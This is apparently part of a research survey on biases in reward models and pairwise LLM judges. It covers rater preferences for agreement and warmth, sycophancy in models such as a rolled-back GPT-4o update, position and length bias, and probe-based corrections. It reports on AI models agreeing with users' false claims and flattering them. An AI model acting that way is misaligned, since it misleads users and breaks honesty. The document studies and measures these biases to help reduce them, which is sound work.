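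The closest thing to a direct intervention is a side result from Hosking and colleagues. Some raters checked each response for errors before giving it an overall score, while others only scored it. For almost every type of error, scores were more closely related to the errors among raters who had checked first. Asking raters to check for errors therefore changes what they reward. The comparison covered only errors, so a natural next experiment would test whether checking also weakens the effect of length or agreement, using the same pairs, two groups of raters, and a regression on both cues for each group.

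### Whether raters want agreement

Raters may favor agreement because they are hurried, but they may also notice that a response endorses a doubtful view and prefer it anyway. In the second case, giving them more time would reduce their preference for padding but not their preference for agreement, and the two biases would have different causes.

Some patterns in Chatbot Arena suggest that haste alone does not explain why raters prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure this preference as the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In Arena, this margin was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. Looking up a fact would not settle most disputes about morality or relationships. The margin also grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the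 user's claim to 16.3 points when a lot did. If haste were the whole explanation, we might expect the margin to shrink when more was at stake, because people would take more care. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers were only playing the user, it did shrink, from 12.5 to 2.9 points.

This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Community Alignment counts against it, because its raters also started their own conversations, yet for invalid claims about morality or relationships they slightly preferred the less agreeable response, by 2.3 points. But Arena usually compares responses from two different models, while Community Alignment's four responses come from one model prompted to give answers with diverse values. We can't tell from these comparisons whether the raters, the instructions or the responses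 caused the difference.

People may want warmth, with agreement as a side effect. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study by Cheng and colleagues of how models protect a user's self-image, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is the measure closest to agreeing with a mistaken view. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported higher rates of social sycophancy among preferred responses in four datasets, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

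*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot seems. Participants associated an excited tone with positive qualities and obsequiousness with negative ones, but uncritical agreement had no clear association either way. Participants also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. Raters who reward empathy could therefore reward sycophancy even if they don't value agreement itself.

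The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. The company named user feedback as one contributor. A user who approves of a flattering answer may enjoy the flattery or may not realise that the answer is wrong, and the feedback looks the same in either case. Because OpenAI reversed the whole update, the rollback can't show how much of the sycophancy came from feedback.

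If raters reward agreement because they miss errors, developers can give them more time, better tools or a list of things to check. If raters want agreement, developers have to overrule some of their labels. Movva and colleagues did this for a different preference. Arena voters often chose responses that complied with harmful requests over refusals. When the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, the resulting reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% without a measurable loss on other skills. A developer could do the same for pairs in which raters preferred agreement with a false claim, but would need a reliable way to find them.

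### Sycophancy without preference labels

Preference labels may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how much it validated users who asked for advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the model was at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

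Just before preference training, a model goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. If those answers came from an assistant trained on human preferences, the model could have picked up the raters' tastes indirectly. Some scores were also so high before preference training that they had little room to rise. SmolLM3, for example, sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time both before and after.

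The labels did not remove the sycophancy either. Sharma and colleagues note that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained. Yang and colleagues' results are for policies, however, and a reward model trained on the same preference data might still have learned to favour agreement.

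Training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of Ibrahim and colleagues (2026). Sycophancy can therefore increase even if raters never choose agreement over correction. This fits the evidence that people reward warmth more consistently than they reward agreement with a mistaken view.

Automated raters can introduce the same problem through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a language model judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model on scores from judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions,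 so the result shows what a badly chosen rubric can do, not what a typical one does. Developers who replace human raters with an automated judge still have to make sure that the rubric does not lead it to mark down necessary corrections as unempathetic.

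## How the order of answers affects pairwise judges

Position bias in pairwise judges is easier to isolate than length bias or sycophancy, because an experimenter can swap the order of the two responses without changing their text.

### The swap test

In the swap test, an experimenter shows a judge two responses, records the verdict, and then shows the same two in the opposite order. A judge without position bias picks the same response both times.

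*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most favoured the first response. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Swapping the order of the answers changed 46.3% of verdicts when GPT-4 was the judge and 82.5% when ChatGPT was, even though the prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's win rate was 2.5% when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

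In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges and later added several open models. They used two benchmarks, MTBench for general chat questions and DevBench for software development tasks. Because a judge's verdict can change by chance, they also repeated some prompts without swapping the order of the answers. On MTBench, GPT-4 gave its most common verdict in 97% of repeats, but only 82% of its verdicts stayed the same after a swap, so chance explains few of the changes.

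The table shows how often five of the judges kept their verdict. The lean runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first response to +1 for one that always picks the second.

| Judge | MTBench: verdict kept, lean | DevBench: verdict kept, lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82%, +0.02 | 83%, −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82%, +0.01 | 76%, +0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80%, −0.05 | 89%, −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57%, +0.18 | 23%, +0.75 |
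| Llama 4 Scout | 79%, +0.05 | 12%, +0.88 |

The same judge can be fairly reliable on one benchmark and choose almost entirely by position on another. Llama 4 Scout looks much like GPT-4 on MTBench, but on DevBench it nearly always picks the second response.

### Why close pairs are affected most

Shi and colleagues found that swapping the order of two responses changed the verdict less often when one was much better than the other. If a judge adds one point to whichever response comes first, swapping them changes the verdict only when their real difference in quality is less than one point. The share of verdicts that change therefore depends on how close the responses are in quality, as well as on the judge's bias. This matters for training, where the responses often come from the same policy and differ little in quality.

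Shi and colleagues' evidence that judges are more consistent when the quality gap is larger is partly circular. They measure the quality gap by how far a model's win rate is from 50%, and they count a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped as half a win. A judge that always chose by position would give every model a win rate of 50%, and so a quality gap of zero. A gap of 40 points is possible only if at least 80% of the verdicts stay the same. The measured gap and consistency would therefore tend to rise together even if real quality had no effect on consistency.

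The earlier experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues avoids some of this problem because it also compared Vicuna with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B. Swapping the answers changed only 5.0% of GPT-4's verdicts on those pairs, compared with 46.3% when Vicuna was paired with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was the judge, swapping still changed 52.5% of the verdicts on the Vicuna and Alpaca pairs, so a clear difference in quality does not stop answer order from affecting a badly biased judge.

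Response length had very little effect on how often verdicts changed, but that does not tell us whether judges with a strong preference for longer responses also have a strong order bias. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee et al., 2023) measured both biases in 16 judges. InstructGPT had the strongest preference for length, choosing the longer response 66% of the time, but it favoured neither position more than random choice would. Baize chose the second response in both orders for 95% of pairs, but chose the longer response only 49% of the time.

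A judge that always chooses by position will pick the longer response exactly half the time when it sees each pair in both orders. A strong position bias can therefore hide a preference for length, which explains some of the apparent evidence that the two biases are separate.

### Judges trained to supply rewards

The judges above are mostly general-purpose models prompted to compare responses. Developers also train judges specifically for this task, often to use their verdicts as rewards. This training does not reliably remove position bias. *JudgeLM* (2023), an early example, still favoured the first answer.

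*FormalRewardBench* pairs correct mathematical proofs with flawed ones and measures accuracy separately for each order. Four of its judges that trained on preference data show large differences:

| Judge | Accuracy with correct proof first | Accuracy with correct proof second |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-72B | 66.4% | 40.8% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 55.6% | 38.8% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% |

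Two of the judges favour the first proof and two favour the second. Even the most accurate model on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5, dropped from 85.0% to 69.7% accuracy when the correct proof moved to second place.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several judges on chat and instruction-following benchmarks. For RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before its verdict, reversing the order of the answers changed accuracy on one benchmark from 29.6% to 75.8%. Two versions of RM-R1, another reasoning judge, varied much less, by averages of about 5 and 6 points across six tests. A developer who tested RRM-7B in only one order could conclude that it was useful or that it was worse than guessing, depending on the order.

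Errors caused by answer order can carry over into training. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of reward models for generated images and other visual content, found that judges, especially smaller ones, were substantially inconsistent when the order of the two outputs was swapped. It warns that a policy could receive contradictory rewards for the same pair of outputs.

### How a transformer makes order matter

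Pairwise judges are transformers, like nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, attention updates a token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only the causal mask and the position encoding make this process depend on a token's position.

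The causal mask limits each token's vector to information from that token and earlier ones. If a judge reads response A and then response B, only the vectors for B can depend on the other response. Swapping the responses reverses this.

Position encoding encodes where each token is in the text. The most common kind, RoPE, rotates the vectors that determine attention weights by an angle proportional to each token's position. The weight between two tokens then depends on their distance as well as their content, and tends to fall as the distance grows. This favours the second response, which is closer to where the judge writes its verdict.

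The causal mask tends to favour the beginning of the text instead. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mixture of all three tokens. In the next layer, it averages the three updated vectors. The first vector still contains only the first token, and the second is half first token and half second, so the third becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third.

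Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers accumulate, in a simplified network that contains only attention. They also analyse what happens when each layer penalises distance. If a token's attention weight falls by a factor of e^(−m) with each step back, its greatest influence after t layers comes from a distance of about

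x* = t/(e^m − 1)

If each step back halves the weight, then e^m = 2 and x* = t, so the peak is about 10 tokens back after 10 layers and 20 tokens back after 20. More layers move the peak towards the beginning of the text, and a stronger distance penalty moves it towards the end. RoPE has an effect similar to that of the penalty, but weaker.

### What happens when researchers change the architecture

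Wu and colleagues tested their theory by training small networks to find an item in a list of eight and report its label. In one experiment, the correct item was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data did not favour any of them. The networks still became biased towards the beginning of the list, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. Adding RoPE or a distance penalty reduced this bias and shifted attention towards later items. Architecture can therefore produce a position bias even without raters or a skewed dataset.

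The training data also affected which positions the networks learned to favour, within the limits set by their architecture. When the correct item was always first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, while networks with only a causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed the architecture of full-sized judges without retraining them. Their method, PINE, lets the tokens of each response attend to the other response. It also gives the responses new positions based on how strongly their contents attend to each other. They prove that the output is then the same whichever response comes first. Both changes are necessary for the proof.

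The effect on accuracy is less clear. For Llama-3-8B on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer, the paper reports a rise from 65.3% with shuffled responses to 73.4% with PINE. But the original judge scored 80.3% when the better response came first and 66.0% when it came second, an average of 73.2%. Accuracy on shuffled pairs should be close to that average, so the 65.3% baseline is surprisingly low. PINE's gain over the average is only about 0.2 points. For Llama-3-70B, using the average as the baseline reduces the gain from 8.7 points to about 3.5.

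The researchers also blocked all attention between the two responses while keeping the position encodings. If RoPE simply favours later text, this should push judges towards the second response. Llama-3-8B did move that way: on the full benchmark it became 9.5 points more accurate when the better response came second. Qwen1.5-7B moved the other way and became 9.1 points more accurate when the better response came first. Both models use a causal mask and RoPE, so what they learned in training must also affect which position they favour.

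*Writing-Zero*, a 2025 study of rewards for creative writing, gives more direct evidence that training matters. It fine-tuned a pairwise judge that at first favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning, the rate at which the judge chose the first response moved towards 50%, though its architecture stayed the same.

An early version of PINE replaced position bias with length bias. It placed each response according to the total attention over its tokens, and longer responses had more tokens to add up. Dividing by the number of tokens corrected the problem. The attempt to fix position bias created the length bias, and the two did not share a cause in the original judge.

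### Whether raters could be the source

People may also favour an answer because of its position, and a judge could learn this from their labels. Koo and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers in both orders. The workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, counting only the position they favoured more, compared with 32% for Vicuna. Random choices would give about 25% for each position, so the human figure could reflect careless answers rather than a real preference for one side.

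When responses are shown in random order, even a real preference among raters for one position only adds noise to a scalar reward model's training data. For example, if the better response has a true lead of one point and raters add one point to whichever response comes first, the measured lead is two points when the better response comes first and zero when it comes second, which averages to the true lead of one point.

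- When the better response comes first, its lead is 2 points and it wins 88.1% of the time.
- When it comes second, its lead is 0 and it wins 50.0% of the time.

If each order is equally likely, the better response's average win rate is (0.881 + 0.500)/2 = 0.690. The reward model therefore fits a lead of ln(0.690/0.310), or about 0.80, instead of 1. Two equally good responses would still each win 50% of the time on average.

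A pairwise judge can learn to favor the first response if its training data keeps the responses in the order that raters saw, even though that order was random. Shuffling the order within each pair again before training removes this cue.

The same arithmetic shows how large a bias non-random ordering can create. Suppose two systems write equally good responses, but one system's response comes first 75% of the time. With the same one-point order effect, the favored system wins 61.6% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.47 for that system's style, about twice the bonus that the length skew in WebGPT implies. If that system also writes longer or more agreeable answers, the rater's order bias becomes length bias or sycophancy in the reward model.

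Developers can easily avoid this, and many researchers already randomise the order of answers. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) randomised the order of spoken responses, which raters had to hear one after the other, and *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomised the order separately for each pair of written answers.

Rater preferences also cannot explain the most extreme case in *FormalRewardBench*. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was trained on correct examples and feedback from a proof checker to write proofs, not to compare responses. As a judge, it was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% of the time when the correct proof came second. It may choose by position because it cannot tell which proof is correct. An order bias can therefore arise without rater preferences, though they could add to it.

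### Fixes that need no account of the data

The simplest fix is to show the judge both orders and average the results. If order adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, that amount has opposite signs in the two orders, so averaging the log-odds cancels it. In the example above, the leads of 2 and 0 average to 1. Averaging the win rates instead gives a smaller lead of 0.80, but still favours neither position.

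Wang, Li and colleagues tested averaging over orders with the number of judgements fixed at six. Taking three in each order, instead of all six in a single random order, raised agreement with human verdicts from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. The test had only 80 questions, so these gains amount to one to three questions. PINE also has no clear advantage over averaging, scoring 66.7% against 65.9% on the full RewardBench with Llama-3-8B.

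The main drawback of comparing answers in both orders is the extra computation. Scoring eight responses one at a time takes eight evaluations, comparing every pair takes 28, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. PINE avoids the second comparison but takes about twice as long to run, and it requires access to the model's internals.

Developers can also train the judge to ignore order. *J1* puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and can restrict the reward to cases where the judge is right in both. The 70-billion-parameter *J1* judge was right in both orders on 60.0% of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 48.6% for the model it started from. Some of this gain probably comes from better judgement rather than less order bias. *ConsistRM* (2026), which uses consistency as a training signal, improved consistency after swaps by 1.4 to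 5.3 points.

Randomizing the order of answers during training may be enough to keep a judge stable when the order changes. Rubric-ARM, the judge introduced in the study that tested RRM-7B, was trained this way with reinforcement learning and varied by only 1.27 points on average across orders. A related judge without that reinforcement learning varied by 2.47 points, so much of Rubric-ARM's stability may come from writing a rubric before the verdict.

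A judge can be consistent when the order of answers changes and still be wrong. On *FormalRewardBench*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same answer in both orders 98.4% of the time but was never right in both. This is why *J1* rewards correct verdicts in both orders rather than agreement alone.

These fixes for position bias work because swapping two responses never changes which one is better. A developer can require the same verdict in both orders without knowing the right answer or where the bias came from. There is no equivalent operation for length, because someone has to check that a shortened or padded response keeps the same content and decide how much detail the prompt calls for.

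Swapping the order of two answers has a partial equivalent for sycophancy. For a factual question, a developer could change the user's stated opinion and require the same answer to win. This works only when the user's opinion should not affect the answer. A request for feedback on an argument, for example, needs a response to that argument. The developer has to separate the two kinds of request before deciding which changes in the verdict count as errors.

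Averaging over orders would also leave length bias and sycophancy in place. If a judge adds one point for length or agreement, it does so in either order, so the full point remains in the average. Scoring responses singly also leaves both biases in place, along with the option-order bias that Fein and colleagues found in scalar reward models.

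## Five reward models tested for all three biases

The experiments so far measured one or two of the biases at a time, usually in different models. Fein and colleagues measured all three in the same five scalar reward models. These models score each response separately, so position bias here means option-order bias.

Three of the models, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs but have different base models, with 8 billion or 0.6 billion parameters. AllenAI-Llama-8B, from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has the same base model as Skywork-Llama-8B but different developers. The fifth model, DeBERTa, dates from 2023 and is much weaker. It scores 26.4%, barely above chance, on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where most questions require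 picking the one good response out of four.

### The three tests

The length test uses school maths problems from a set called GSM8K and measures length bias by how much padding a correct solution changes its win rate against an incorrect one. The concise correct solutions averaged about 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded correct ones 477.

DeBERTa preferred the concise correct solution to the incorrect one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When the correct solution was padded, the figure rose to 83.7% because DeBERTa favoured the longer text. The four newer models preferred the correct solution less often when it was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, losing four-fifths of its margin over chance.

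The sycophancy test uses multiple-choice questions from GSM8K (maths), MMLU (exam questions), PlausibleQA (factual questions) and BigBench (a mixed collection). In each question, the user suggests a wrong option. The test includes only questions that the reward model gets right without a suggestion, so the ideal rate of agreement is zero. The actual rate ranged from 23.7% to 63.3%. In four of the five models, the rate was highest on maths, perhaps because checking a calculation is harder than recalling a fact. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, accepted 51.0% of wrong suggestions on GSM8K but 11.7% on PlausibleQA.

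When the user suggested the right answer to these questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed 95.9% of the time. DeBERTa agreed 60.2% of the time, slightly less often than it agreed with wrong suggestions. A model that picks at random among four options is right about a quarter of the time, so DeBERTa probably got many of its correct answers by chance.

To test option-order bias, the researchers put the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and recorded the accuracy at each position. They report the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For example, accuracies of 60%, 70%, 70% and 80% give a standard deviation of about 7 points.

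| Model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Change in accuracy after padding | Agreement with wrong suggestions | Option-order spread: MMLU, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | +34.2 points | 63.3% | 15.0, 27.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | −25.0 points | 58.3% | 5.3, 10.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | −11.8 points | 43.1% | 1.4, 17.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | −7.5 points | 30.8% | 0.8, 7.6 |
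| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | −13.9 points | 23.7% | 2.0, 7.8 |

Option-order bias also changed direction. DeBERTa did best when the correct option came last, while the newer models did better when it came first than when it came last. This fits Wu and colleagues' theory that a causal mask biases a model towards the beginning of a text, because only the newer models have one. But DeBERTa differs from the newer models in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the mask is responsible.

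### Why length bias reversed and sycophancy did not

Fein and colleagues link the reversal of length bias to data curation. For the Skywork models, Liu and colleagues describe curation that covered more than length. Human annotators had to look up factual claims and have code executed before choosing a response. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human labels as examples, and reward models helped filter millions of others.

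When annotators had written guidance and tools for checking, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses. Such checking is close to the remedy for rater shortcuts, although people checked only a small part of the final dataset.

Sycophancy is lower in the Skywork models than in DeBERTa, but length bias has reversed, so the Skywork models favour shorter answers. If hurried raters were the only source of both biases, better checking should have moved both towards zero without reversing either. Something else must also have pushed against length, or against something that usually comes with it, such as repetition. The two biases could still have started with the same raters, but they no longer depend on exactly the same influences.

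The evidence that curation caused the reversal is indirect, because DeBERTa differs from the newer models in size, architecture and data. A proper test would be to train two copies of one base model, one on the curated pairs and the other on the original pairs, then measure all three biases in both.

The reversal also depends on the test. In RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rise with response length, at rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those responses differ in content as well as length, so some of the correlation may reflect useful detail. A reward model can give higher scores to longer answers in general and still give a lower score to a padded solution to a simple maths problem. A developer who checks only the overall correlation could penalise length further and push the scores of padded solutions even lower.

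### Whether large biases occur together

The models with the largest length gaps also tend to have the most sycophancy and option-order bias. The rank correlations below are this reference's own calculation from the published figures. They ignore the direction of the length gap and compare only its size. With five models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/120

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on two measures. From largest to smallest length gap, the order is DeBERTa, AllenAI-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Llama-8B. Their ranks for wrongful agreement are 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.7.

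| | Wrongful agreement | Option order, MMLU | Option order, GSM8K | Low RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of length gap | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrongful agreement | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With only five models, correlations this high can easily arise by chance. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 14 (about 12%) give a correlation of at least 0.7. A perfect match, as on MMLU, has a probability of only 1 in 120, but MMLU is just one of four question sets. The length gap correlates with option-order spread at 0.7 on GSM8K and PlausibleQA, and at about 0.6 on BigBench. The two option-order columns correlate with each other at only 0.7, so two measurements of the same bias agree no better than measurements of different biases.

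Small changes to the comparison also weaken the pattern:

- Without DeBERTa, the correlation between the length gap and wrongful agreement falls from 0.7 to 0.4.
- Among the three Skywork models alone, it is −0.5.
- With all five models, but with the direction of the length gap included, it is 0.3.
- When the prompt lists the options in a sentence instead of labelling them A to D, the correlation between the length gap and option-order bias on GSM8K falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

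The five models are also not independent. Three of them share their data and training method, and AllenAI-Llama-8B may share some of that data. Malik and colleagues used two collections of preference data, one from an earlier Skywork project, and Liu and colleagues also started their curation from an earlier Skywork dataset.

The models' general quality could explain the correlations between the biases without any shared cause. Ranking the models from lowest to highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts the size of each bias about as well as the biases predict one another. On GSM8K, this ranking exactly matches the ranking by option-order spread.

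A weaker model can look more biased than a stronger one even if it gives a cue no more weight. Suppose the correct answer's lead over an incorrect one varies between questions, with a standard deviation of one point. A weak model gives the correct answer an average lead of zero, and a strong model gives it 1.5 points. If both subtract half a point when the correct answer is padded, the weak model's accuracy falls from 50% to 31%, while the strong model's falls from 93% to 84%. The measured bias is about twice as large in the weak model, although the penalty is the same. The same would happen if both gave an incorrect answer a bonus for agreeing with the user or for being option A.

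Two pairs of models allow a slightly better comparison. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B have the same base model but different training data, and AllenAI-Llama-8B is worse on all three biases. This could be because the biases share a cause in the data, or because the Skywork data produced a better reward model overall.

Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B have the same training data but different base models. The Qwen version has a larger length gap (13.9 points versus 7.5) but a lower rate of wrongful agreement (23.7% versus 30.8%). Changing the base model therefore moved the two biases in opposite directions, which a single cause that raises or lowers all the biases together cannot explain.

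### Removing a direction from the model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases inside the reward models. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the response as a vector. A direction in the space of these vectors is a line along which some property varies.

To find a direction for length, the researchers averaged the vectors for padded correct answers and the vectors for concise correct answers. They then subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to a length of one:

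p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / size of that difference

Here h⁺ is the vector for a padded answer and h⁻ is the vector for a concise one. Each comes from the model's final layer, at the last token of the response. This method is called a difference-of-means probe. To remove the direction, they subtracted the part of each vector that lies along it:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

The dot product p·h measures how far the vector extends along p. Setting α to 1 removes that part completely, and smaller values remove only some of it. For option order, the researchers built a direction for each of the four letters and made them perpendicular to each other, so that they did not remove any overlap twice.

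In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, r = w·h + b. Removing p therefore changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p). If a padded answer extends three units further along p than a concise one, and the score falls by half a point per unit, removing p raises the padded answer's score by 1.5 points relative to the concise one. The correction depends only on how far the response extends along p, not on whether the response is correct.

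| Model | Change in accuracy after padding: before, after removal | Option-order spread on GSM8K: before, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2, +0.8 | 27.7, 4.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0, −6.4 | 10.8, 7.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8, −3.0 | 17.2, 16.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5, −5.5 | 7.6, 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9, −3.1 | 7.8, 6.4 |

Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in every model, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. In the newer models, accuracy rose on padded answers and hardly changed on concise ones. DeBERTa's gap closed because its accuracy on padded answers fell to 46.6%. The correction removed its preference for long text but could not give it the ability to recognise correct solutions.

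After the correction, option-order bias on GSM8K fell significantly in DeBERTa, AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, but not in the other two models. A developer would have to test the correction on each reward model before relying on it.

Neither correction required retraining the models, and on GSM8K the researchers built the directions from only 500 examples. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with either correction. The length correction also worked in best-of-N selection on new prompts.

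### Why removal fails for sycophancy

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built a direction from responses that gave the user's suggested answer and responses that gave a different one. Removing it often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions but also reduced the benefit of correct ones. The table gives simple averages over the four question sets. The column for correct suggestions covers questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

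| Model | Accepts a wrong suggestion: before, after removal | Accepts a correct suggestion: before, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67%, 64% | 44%, 29% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52%, 50% | 82%, 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46%, 35% | 47%, 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29%, 24% | 39%, 27% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26%, 18% | 44%, 26% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B lost most of its ability to benefit from a correct suggestion and gained almost nothing in return. On maths, the rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

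The formula explains the trade-off. Suppose a reward model gives a one-point bonus for agreeing with the user. If the user suggests a wrong answer that would otherwise score half a point below the right one, the bonus makes the wrong answer win, so removing the bonus corrects the ranking. If the user suggests the right answer and the model would otherwise score it half a point below a wrong one, removing the bonus creates an error. The correction removes the bonus in both cases because the direction encodes only whether the response agrees with the user.

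Deferring to users helps if they are usually right about questions the reward model gets wrong. A developer who wants scores independent of the user's opinion might accept the loss.

### What the repeated-projection test measures

Fein and colleagues call length and option-order biases "low-complexity" and sycophancy "high-complexity". In an appendix, they support this distinction with a test called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier on the reward model's final-layer vectors to tell two groups of responses apart, remove the direction the classifier used, and train another classifier on what remains. If one direction carried most of the information, the second classifier should do little better than chance.

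The measure of separation is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. For length, the AUC began between 0.84 and 1.00 and fell to between 0.51 and 0.77. For option order, it began between 0.64 and 0.94 and fell to between 0.51 and 0.54. For sycophancy, it began between 0.49 and 0.77, so most of the models had little separation to remove.

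However, the sycophancy test was harder than the length test. The classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, whereas in the length test it had to separate padded answers from concise ones. An equivalent length test would require separating useless padding from useful detail, which might also be hard for the classifier.

The low AUC therefore does not show that agreement is a complicated feature inside these models. Agreement could lie along one line, as length does, with correct and incorrect agreement at the same end, which would explain why removing the line affects both. Sycophancy would then be hard to remove because agreeing is often correct, whereas padding a school maths solution never makes it more correct.

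### A linear correction that did reduce sycophancy

An earlier experiment reduced sycophancy with a linear probe. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to give each response a sycophancy score S and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward:

new reward = R − λS

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. The probe read the model's vectors from a middle layer and needed only about 400 examples.

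The labels also differed from those of Fein and colleagues. Papadatos and Freedman noticed that a probe trained only on matters of opinion would learn to penalise all agreement, so they added examples with a known right answer. They labelled a response as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong, and counted agreement with a correct user as non-sycophantic.

They tested the penalty on requests for feedback on poems that the user said they really liked or really disliked. For each opinion, they measured how often the feedback was more positive than feedback given when the user stated no opinion. The difference between the two rates shows how much the feedback follows the user's opinion.

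They then applied best-of-N with up to 32 replies to each request. Choosing from more replies made the feedback more sycophantic under the original score of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but less sycophantic with the penalty. With Starling-RM, a smaller model, choosing from more replies reduced sycophancy even under the original score, and the penalty reduced it further.

These results do not contradict the failure that Fein and colleagues found. A poem has no correct rating, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty also suppressed correct agreement. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on general performance for later work. Their method also used different labels and a different layer from Fein and colleagues', and a penalty instead of removal, so we can't tell which of these led to the different results.

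The choice of layer may matter. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues studied language models that write answers, not reward models. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction for agreeing with true claims was almost identical to the direction for agreeing with false claims (cosine similarity of about 0.99). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the directions were nearly at right angles. They partly realigned from layer 30 onwards.

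Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the rates of correct agreement and praise changed by an average of about 1 point at most. If reward models work similarly, a probe in the final layer would miss some of the separation in earlier layers.

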